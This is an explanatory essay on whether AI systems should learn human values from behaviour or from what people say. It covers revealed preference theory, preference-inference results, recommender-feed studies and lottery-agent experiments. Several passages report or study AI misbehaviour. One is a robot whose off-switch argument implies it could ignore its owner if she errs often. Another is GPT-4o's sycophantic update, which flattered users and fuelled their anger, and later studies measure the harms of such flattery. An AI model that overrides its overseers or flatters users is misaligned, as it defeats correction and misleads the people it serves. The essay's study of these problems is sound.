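One reason for AI systems to learn our values from behaviour is that we find it hard to say what we want. Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, and that a capable machine pursuing a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. For example, social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks can do so by making users more predictable instead of showing them what they like.

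Russell therefore proposes that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. That can include what people say, since speech is also behaviour. Russell expects people to teach machines deliberately as well as letting machines observe them.

Uncertainty about whether a plan is good for people gives a machine a reason to let them switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan would leave its owner 10 points better off and a 40% chance that it would leave her 10 points worse off. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average (6 − 4). If she stops the plan whenever it is bad and never when it is good, the average rises to 6.

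That benefit depends on her judgment. If she is wrong 20% of the time, deferring to her is worth 4 points. If she is wrong more than 40% of the time, it is worth less than 2, and by its own estimate the robot would do better to ignore her. Her authority over this robot therefore depends on the robot's estimate of how often she is right.

Economists began to infer preferences from choices much earlier. In *revealed preference theory*, which Paul Samuelson started to develop in 1938, a shopper who picks an apple over a pear prefers the apple. If she then picks a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple, no ranking fits her choices. As long as she avoids such contradictions, an economist can give each option a number, called its *utility*, so that she always picks the available option with the highest number.

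Working this way makes sense because economists have far more data on choices than on states of mind, and because choices involve trade-offs. A person who pays $50 more for a phone that doesn't track her shows that she will give something up for privacy, which she wouldn't show just by saying that it matters to her. The theory also works without an account of how she reached her decision, which is useful if people are as unreliable about that as the stockings experiment suggests.

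A common objection to revealed preference theory is that choices reveal preferences only if we know what the person believes, such as whether she knows that the phone she is buying tracks her. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that economists must describe the options as the buyer sees them (here, "a phone that doesn't track me, as far as I know"), but argues that they can otherwise keep their method.

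Recent theorists are also more careful about what they infer from choices. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) test whether a division of goods could be efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. They use people's past choices instead of assuming that economists know people's utilities. They derive a partial ranking of the options from those choices and a standard assumption about the shape of people's preferences, and they leave the other comparisons undecided. But their test still assumes that people choose what they prefer.

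### Opposite goals can explain the same behaviour

Suppose a woman opens a social media feed on 80% of nights, which is odds of 4 to 1. With β = 1, the formula predicts this if opening the feed is worth about 1.39 points more to her than leaving it closed, because exp(1.39) is about 4.

The formula also gives 80% if β is 2 and the feed is worth only 0.69 points more than leaving it closed, because the result depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. That ambiguity is harmless, since she prefers the feed either way. But two minus signs cancel, so the formula also gives 80% if β is −1 and the feed is worth 1.39 points less than leaving it closed. In that case she would rather not open the feed, but she tends to pick the option she likes less.

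Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns a person's goals into actions, biases and mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Here are some explanations of the same 80%.

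| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Evenings with the feed | She usually picks what she prefers |
| Evenings without the feed | She usually picks what she likes least |
| Evenings without the feed | She chooses sensibly in general but often gives in to this temptation |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit that has nothing to do with her goals |

Watching a person for longer doesn't solve the problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann show remains even if the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also show that if we assume nothing about how people choose, then whatever an AI system does for someone, there is a possible goal for which its actions fall short by at least half as much as the worst possible actions could.

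Other ambiguities are easier to resolve. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that van der Laan and others recently showed that researchers can determine the exact rewards if they know a way of acting that earns zero reward on average in every situation. For example, if never opening the feed counts as zero, then opening it is worth 1.39 points when β is 1. But this fixes only the zero point, so it doesn't show that β is positive.

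Behaviour can also leave a person's beliefs unclear. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for AI agents, whose past actions may fit several models of how the world works. Those models can imply different actions once circumstances change. Similarly, the woman may open the feed because she expects to find her friends there or because she likes the videos, and we may not find out which until her friends leave.

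### Why simpler explanations don't solve the problem

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. We might hope that the same preference would automatically rule out explanations of behaviour that nobody seriously believes, such as that a man who eats lunch every day is trying to starve and failing.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour is not enough to infer her values. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. A sensible explanation has to include her complicated biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate program would have to specify all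 of this.

An empty explanation can be much shorter, because it needs only a description of what she does, the claim that she wants to do exactly that, and an instruction to pick whatever she wants most. The explanation that she wants nothing and acts from habit is about as short.

The program for the sensible explanation can also be changed to reverse the man's goals. With a minus sign in front of his goals and another in front of his planner, it produces the same behaviour. The new program is hardly any longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer the version in which he wants his lunch. An AI system that chose the reversed version would try to keep him from eating.

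The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than empty ones, and they give arguments for this but no proof. The point about minus signs doesn't depend on that conjecture, and it seems to me more worrying.

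People nevertheless work out each other's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. A system can therefore infer goals from behaviour, but only if its developers have built in some of these assumptions.

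### Enjoyment or temptation

Assuming that people are roughly rational would rule out the explanation that the man is trying to starve. It helps much less with the woman and her feed, because people do give in to temptation. Suppose we consider only two explanations. Either she enjoys the feed and opens it on the 80% of nights when she has time, or she would rather not open it but resists on only 20% of nights.

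Both explanations predict that she will open it on 80% of nights. If they seem equally likely at the start, they will still seem equally likely after a thousand nights.

Now suppose she says she wishes she didn't open it. Let the probability that she would say this be 0.9 if she is giving in to temptation and 0.2 if she enjoys the feed. (People who enjoy something may still complain about it, perhaps because they feel they ought to.) The chance that it is temptation is now

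(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

We learned more from her one sentence than from a thousand nights of data. But the result depends on how far we trust the sentence and how likely we thought temptation was beforehand. If 60% of people who enjoy their feeds also complain about screen time, the chance of temptation rises only to 60%. If we had initially put the chance of temptation at 10%, her statement would raise it to 33%.

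The record of her nights can't determine the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. Adding speech doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result either, because it applies to everything a person does, including what she says. She might always say the opposite of what she wants. Setting the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.2 assumes that she doesn't, which is a normative assumption close to first-person authority as Doyle defines it.

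### Treating statements as choices

Jeon and colleagues offer a way to include statements without a separate theory of language. They treat almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and translate each option into things the robot could do. Switching a robot off, for instance, is a choice to stop it rather than let it carry on, so it should lower the robot's estimate of how good its plan was. Even shoes lined up neatly by the door are evidence, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them.

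The robot interprets a sentence the same way. "Do not go over the water" stands for all the routes that avoid the water, and its score is the average reward of those routes. The robot assumes the speaker is more likely to choose sentences with higher scores, and uses the same exponential formula as for any other choice.

This formula can produce the figures of 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose the woman can say either "I'm happy with the feed", which stands for evenings with the feed, or "I wish I didn't open it", which stands for evenings without it. With β = 1, she has a 20% chance of complaining if evenings with the feed are worth 1.39 points more to her than evenings without it, and a 90% chance if they are worth 2.2 points less.

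However, if the same formula with the same β were applied to her nights, they would far outweigh what she says. If evenings without the feed were worth 2.2 points more to her, the formula would predict that she opens it on only 10% of nights. A night with the feed would then favour enjoyment by 8 to 1 (0.8 against 0.1), and a night without it would favour the other explanation by 4.5 to 1 (0.9 against 0.2). After four nights with the feed and one without, the odds would be about 900 to 1 in favour of enjoyment. Her complaint would reduce them only to about 200 to 1.

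So besides counting her statements as evidence, the model must allow that what she does at night may be a worse guide to what she wants than what she says, for instance by giving the two different values of β. How much worse is partly an empirical question, and studies such as *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) have begun to compare the two signals.

Jeon and colleagues point out that the robot may also be wrong about which options the person had. If it assumes that its owner could have switched it off, it will take her failure to do so as approval, even if she was asleep.

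### Feeds that are hard to stop using

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models temptation. It compares a social media platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each post or video, the thoughtful side still wants more with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, which makes the user go on to the next one whether or not she wants to. On average, she sees 1 / (1 − q) items that she wants and p / (1 − p) that she doesn't.

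Suppose each item she wants is worth 2 points to her, and the time any item takes would be worth 1 point if she spent it on something else. Then she gains 1 point from each item she wants and loses 1 point on each one she doesn't.

| | Feed A (q = 0.9, p = 0) | Feed B (q = 0.83, p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Items she wants | 10 | 6 |
| Items she doesn't want | 0 | 4 |
| Average session | 10 items | 10 items |
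| Net value to her | 10 points | 2 points |

A company that measures only the length of her sessions can't tell these feeds apart, even if it wants to make her happy. If it makes feed B harder to stop using, her sessions will grow from 10 items towards 12. At 12 items, she would be seeing six she doesn't want and her net gain would be zero. Any further increase would make her stop visiting. The company would see engagement rise steadily until one of its most active users quit.

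Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were with a session, or asking how long they wanted to spend and comparing that with how long they stayed. Companies get far fewer survey answers than clicks, but they could use the answers to learn which kinds of content make long sessions a bad sign. Some behaviour helps too, such as how people respond when the app suggests a break. If many leave right away, they probably hadn't wanted to stay.

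Kleinberg and colleagues also openly make the normative assumption that a person's actual preferences are those of her thoughtful side. Most people would probably agree about impulsively eating crisps, but it is less obvious that someone who impulsively stays up talking to a friend has acted against her actual preferences.

In the model's basic version, the user's thoughtful side decides whether to open the app, and temptation only keeps the user there. If a woman opens her feed on 80% of nights, this version would imply that her visits are worthwhile on balance. The model could explain why she wishes she didn't open it only if the impulsive side could open the app too.

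### Allowing for limited time and experience

Other researchers have looked for assumptions about human error that are less specific than a list of temptations. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend *resource rationality*, the idea that many apparent mistakes are sensible ways of using limited time and attention. People act from habit, for example, because planning every action would take too much effort. On this view, a decision someone has thought about for longer is better evidence of what they want. If the woman spends a week considering whether to delete the app and then deletes it, the deletion should count for more than her opening the app when she is tired.

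Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. It seems to rule out the person who always picks the worst option, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to carry out. They also objected to explaining biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced, because human goals differ from what evolution selects for. That objection is weaker against a version that counts only the effort of thinking.

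People also make mistakes because they are new to something. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer a person's goals while she is still learning how to achieve them. In one version of the problem, her choices gradually approach those the exponential formula predicts. In the other, her average shortfall compared with a good fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. They prove that some inference methods are reliable under these conditions and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

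This would suit someone who is still discovering which settings make her feed worth reading, but not someone who has regretted opening hers every night for five years, because her choices aren't getting any closer to what she wants.

### Values that a ranking leaves out

All these methods assume that a reward function or a ranking of options can represent what a person wants. Some critics think such representations leave out much of what people mean by their values.

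Sen (1977) argues in *Rational Fools* that choices alone are not enough to judge what people prefer or how well their lives are going. There are other sources of information about both, and a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. If a woman gives up an evening to visit a sick relative, the visit counts as her preference under a theory based only on choices, whether she went for pleasure or out of duty.

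Sen also thinks the theory explains very little, because it uses preferences to explain behaviour and then defines preferences by behaviour. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a related complaint that economists expect a single ranking to describe a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what ought to be done and her choices, although these can all differ. The woman with the feed could enjoy it, think it is bad for her, believe she should be reading to her children, and open it anyway.

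AI researchers have inherited this problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises them for largely accepting, without considering alternatives, that a person's values or goals can be inferred from her behaviour.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, beauty and health. If we know only that someone preferred one film to another, we can't tell whether she chose it because it was funny or because it was short, so we can't predict well what she will want next. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which the person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides.

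People can't always weigh their values against each other. Someone choosing between staying poor in a democracy and moving to a country that offers security but no political freedom may find neither option better, without regarding them as equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because it has to give each option a number, which makes one better or the two exactly equal. Simple reward functions also represent promises poorly, because they score each moment separately, and whether an action keeps a promise depends on what the person said earlier.

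Some newer methods keep values separate for longer before combining them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues start with a list of named values and learn from demonstrations how well each action serves each value and how much weight each person gives to each value. They tested this in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

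Naming the values makes the result easier to check, since a driver can look at her weights and object that the one on safety is too low. But the weights can be hard to learn when values overlap. If the quickest route is also the safest, taking it doesn't show whether she cared about speed or safety. The method also combines the values into a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in speed can always make up for a loss of safety. Some people would reject that trade however much time it saved.

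Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about what people mean by such concepts. They suggest that language models could supply some of the missing information, because they learn from text how people use words like "helpful" and "honest". People's statements would then have a different role than in Jeon and colleagues' formula. The woman's complaint about her feed is further evidence about which evenings she prefers, but an assistant can also use her reason for it, such as "I'm neglecting my friends", to work out what would count as an improvement. Hiding the app wouldn't be an improvement if she then spent the evening watching television alone.

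## Choose between what people say and what they do: experiments with AI systems

If an assistant knows how often a woman opens her feed and also knows that she wishes she didn't, it needs a rule for choosing between her behaviour and her words. Her behaviour alone can't settle what she wants, but that doesn't show how well an assistant would serve her by following her words instead. Researchers have begun to build systems that follow behaviour and systems that follow what people say, and to compare them. The results have depended largely on what each experiment counted as success.

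### Lottery choices and written instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang had 267 American adults make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. A typical pair might be $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40 (these amounts are invented). Participants then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices between similar lotteries.

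The researchers paid out one lottery, picked at random from those the participant and the agents had chosen, so careless instructions could cost the participant money. They didn't tell participants that the new choices would be used to score the agents, because people might then have tried to match what they had written.

| What the agent knew about the person | Share of later choices it matched |
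|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

An agent given no information about a person still matched 65% of her choices, presumably because people often choose alike. Her instructions raised the match to 71%, and her choices raised it to 74%. The lead for choices is small, but it appeared on both easy and hard questions. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to equal the instructions. Two from easy questions raised the match only to 68%, because an answer that nearly everyone gives reveals little about one person.

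Being in words can't alone explain why the instructions did worse, because the AI-written descriptions were also in words and did about as well as the choices. Those descriptions were much longer, though, averaging 1,546 characters compared with 239 for the participants' own. Participants used words like "highest" and "chance" five times as often as the AI did, while the AI used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. An instruction like "go for the highest chance of winning" doesn't specify how much money an agent should give up for a slightly better chance. A choice between two lotteries at least shows which side of that trade-off the participant took.

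Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the other 27%. With 13 questions, each match changed an agent's score by almost eight percentage points, so many of these individual results must have been due to luck. Luck may also help explain why participants were bad at predicting which agent would do better for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the better agent when asked to choose one to act for them, which is not significantly more than chance. Those who picked their instructions expected them to do better, but on average their choices did better. So a person's confidence in her instructions is a poor reason to expect them to predict her choices better.

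### When instructions and choices conflict

Ellis and Huang also gave agents a person's instructions and her choices together. The agents in the table ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its predictions from the instructions alone and from the choices alone differed on 25% of the questions, and when it had both, it followed the instructions in 67% of those cases. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the predictions differed on 28% of the questions, and the model followed the instructions in only 49% of those cases.

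Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from the companies' training methods, since Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals. They didn't vary the training, so this is a guess. Whatever the cause, someone who switches from one company's agent to another's may unknowingly change how much weight the agent gives to what she says.

The arithmetic used earlier for the German jobseekers also shows how often each source was right in a conflict. With Claude, predictions from the choices were three percentage points more accurate overall than predictions from the instructions. In every 100 questions, the choices were therefore right in about 14 of the 25 conflicts and the instructions in about 11. When the two predictions agreed, they were right about 80% of the time (60 of 75). As with the jobseekers, predictions are much more reliable when the sources agree, and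 in a conflict neither source is much better than a coin toss.

A prediction counts as right here if it matched a later choice. This favours an agent that learned from earlier choices, much as scoring against questionnaires favours a model trained on them. Suppose a woman takes the certain $30 over the 80% chance of $40, but then takes a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair has the same prizes with both chances divided by four, so by the standard theory of rational choice she should have chosen the same prize both times. Three quarters of the participants showed at least one reversal of this general kind. Each extra reversal went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for predictions based on instructions and 2.6 points for predictions based on choices.

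Now suppose she had written "take the higher average payment". An agent that obeys her will take the $40 gamble both times, since it averages $32 against $30 in the first pair and $8 against $7.50 in the second. The experiment would mark the agent wrong on the first pair, whether she really values certainty and left it out of her instructions or thinks of her choice as a lapse that the rule was supposed to prevent.

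The experiment therefore shows which source better predicts a person's next choice, but it can't show which better reflects her values. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that her true preferences may be unclear when what she says conflicts with what she does, for example because of temptation. Small lotteries probably involve less temptation than a social media feed, so they are a favourable setting for relying on behaviour.

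### Recommending what people ideally want to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one set of models to predict the first rating and another to predict the second. Both sets based their predictions on how likely a person said she was to read each of 42 other articles now or save it for later.

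Next, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles, and each received one recommendation from a set of ten other articles. The recommendation was either the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two differed. For instance, the "ideal" models were more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" models were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

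| Outcome (ratings from 1 to 7) | Recommended what they actually wanted | Recommended what they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company would keep the first system if it judged by clicks, and the second if it asked users whether their time was well spent. The difference in clicks also matters to users, because on a real website most people would have skipped the "ideal" article and got nothing from it. In the experiment, everyone had to read the recommended article so that the researchers could compare the two systems on equal terms.

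The experiment is often relevant to disputes about what people say and what they do, but it doesn't quite compare the two. Participants in the training study stated their "actual" preferences as well as their "ideal" ones. The outcomes on which the "ideal" system did better were also self-reported, within minutes of reading. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions may, for that reason, say the article left her better off. The evidence for the "ideal" system would be more convincing if people chose to keep it after using both systems for a month.

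### What Twitter users engage with and what they want to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the algorithm Twitter was already using to select tweets, mainly by predicting what each user would engage with. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of ten tweets for each. One set came from the top of the user's algorithmic feed, and the other contained the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

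Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the latest tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with the latest tweets. The algorithm's selection was also angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24).

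The researchers then simulated a third feed by ranking each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's own answers and keeping the top ten. Users were bound to like these tweets more, since their answers had selected them. The tweets were also less angry and less partisan, which the selection method didn't guarantee. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A user who wants a calmer feed but also wants to hear from people she disagrees with might get the calmer feed and lose the opposing views.

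Nobody used this third feed, and the algorithm had picked half of the tweets the feed could draw on. Milli and colleagues think people might have accepted civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more tweets to choose from.

It also matters which behaviour a system learns from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared 715 users' stated values, such as tradition and caring for others, with the values expressed in posts on the same site, now called X. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' stated values fairly well (average correlation 0.30). Among those posts, the algorithm promoted values that correlated slightly negatively with the stated ones (−0.15). The table shows how well the values in posts matched users' own for three types of engagement.

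| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply in order to argue. According to code the company published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system that treats replies as a sign of interest may therefore show people more of what they argue against. Epstein and colleagues offer this as an explanation that still needs a causal test. Their figures for these actions come from only 149 people, and few of the actions were replies. Still, the pattern fits the idea that deliberate acts, such as following an account, are better evidence of what someone values than quick reactions.

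### Training on approval

Chatbot companies can also ask users whether they liked an answer. A thumbs-up is a statement, but it resembles a click in that people give it quickly and before they know how the advice will turn out.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company relied more on this signal. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

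Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' judgment and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days after the release. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

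Approval can rise while answers get worse. Suppose 80 of 100 users are right about something and 20 are wrong. An honest assistant agrees with the 80, and 72 of them give it a thumbs-up. It corrects the other 20, and 8 of them give it a thumbs-up, so its approval rate is 80%. A flattering assistant agrees with everyone. It gets a thumbs-up from the same 72 users and from 16 of the 20 who are wrong, so its approval rate is 88%. A company that compares only these rates will release the flattering assistant, which misleads one user in five.

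Later experiments support part of this story. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. People whose chatbot sided with them rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again, according to the study's 2025 preprint.

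The researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Many people would prefer almost any other response, and some of the users may have been in the right. The team's other experiments avoid that last problem by using imagined conflicts in which online readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. In those experiments, agreement had an even larger effect on people's sense of being right.

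Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to create an "objective" version and two flattering versions of one model, and compared them with an ordinary version that had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a different answer, the objective version was accurate 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%. Nearly 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

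Naveed and Fain contrast this with a survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they want from AI. The survey and the ratings don't necessarily conflict, since someone can want the truth and dislike how an assistant tells it. The objective version was instructed to remain respectful, but users may still have found it curt. Its greater accuracy also didn't produce detectably better emails.

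People seem to like flattery only up to a point. In Naveed and Fain's study, neither flattering version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investing and sharing money, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. They rated a more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again.

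The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was much more likely to mention an argument that supported what the participant was inclined to do. But talking to it brought participants who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would drive these participants further apart. Participants seem to have learned from its answers despite the slant, and they became more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

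These results are compatible if approval rises as a chatbot goes from hostile to fairly agreeable then levels off or falls. In that case, training on approval wouldn't keep increasing flattery, but it would still penalise an assistant that corrected people more than current ones do.

Some effects may also appear only after a person has given a rating. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for people over AI was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of a neutral chatbot. This seems to be mainly because they felt understood. A thumbs-up would record that feeling as a success regardless of any effect on their friendships.

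### Four ways to handle a conflict

Developers can have an assistant follow what a person does, follow what the person says, combine the two, or tell the person what it has inferred and ask about it.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow behaviour | Plentiful data that include trade-offs | Copies lapses and quarrels | Lottery experiment; feeds in everyday use |
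| Follow statements | Lets people reject their own habits | Leaves things out, and can reward flattery | Lottery experiment; article recommendations; a simulated Twitter feed |
| Weight both | Each source can correct the other | Someone must choose the weights | Some use by platforms; lottery agents given both sources |
| Show the inferred description and ask | The person can correct it | She may accept a wrong description | None of these experiments |

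Following behaviour makes most sense when people choose deliberately and seldom regret their choices. Someone who always books an aisle seat shouldn't have to state that preference. The argument is much weaker when someone has said she wants to use a feed less, because the assistant would be treating the habit she complains about as evidence of what she wants.

A person can change direction at once by saying what she now wants, without first building up a record of new behaviour. But what people say is rarely complete. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets one with an extremely long layover. People also leave out some of their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the topics that 698 users of a news service said they preferred with the articles they clicked on. For 77% of them, the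 topic they clicked on most was on their list, but the lists missed much of the variety in what they read.

Milli and colleagues report that many platforms already combine what users say with what they do, at least to some extent. The platforms survey some users about particular posts, train a model to predict the answers, and add the predictions to the ranking. At a workshop, experts from seven platforms agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. But users answer few surveys, so for most posts the "stated preference" is itself a prediction. It can be wrong about what a user would say, and she may never get the chance to correct it.

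The weights also contain a judgment about what matters. Suppose a platform gives clicks a weight of w and survey answers a weight of 1 − w. A user has a 50% chance of clicking on a scandal and a 30% chance of calling it worth her time. For a serious article the figures are 40% and 60%. The serious article ranks higher if

0.4w + 0.6(1 − w) > 0.5w + 0.3(1 − w)

which is true when w is below 0.75. An experiment can find the weight that produces the most clicks or the most satisfied users, but the platform has to decide which of these it wants.

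The fourth design is most appealing where values are at stake, because it leaves the decision to the person. The lottery experiment suggests it is feasible, since the AI-written descriptions predicted choices about as well as the choices themselves did. But Ellis and Huang didn't show participants the descriptions of themselves, so we don't know whether participants would have recognised themselves or wanted an agent to act on the descriptions.

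People may not notice when an AI system describes them wrongly. False readings from a sleep tracker changed how people said they felt, and people shown a face they hadn't chosen often gave reasons for choosing it. A developer could measure this by showing some participants a description of someone else and telling them only afterwards. Suppose 80% accept their own description and 60% accept a stranger's. If half of an assistant's descriptions were right and half were as wrong as a stranger's would be, then out of 200 descriptions, people would accept 80 right ones and 60 wrong ones. A person's acceptance would raise the chance that her description was right only from 50% to 57%.

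Asking two separate questions would help. "Do you usually choose the safer option?" is about her behaviour, so the assistant can use her record to correct her answer. "Should I choose the safer option for you?" asks for a decision that is hers to make, whatever she has chosen before. As with the borrower's forecast, the assistant should get her answer before revealing what it has inferred, at least in a trial.

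An assistant could also ask questions only when the two sources conflict. In the lottery experiment, Claude would have had to ask about 25 of every 100 choices. If people's answers matched what they would have chosen, it would have been right about those 25 and about 60 of the other 75, for a total of 85%, compared with 74% using choices alone. Nobody has tested this rule on the lotteries, and people might get tired of the questions. The assistant could guess when a purchase is cheap and the user can return it, but it should ask before buying a non-refundable ticket with a 20-hour layover.
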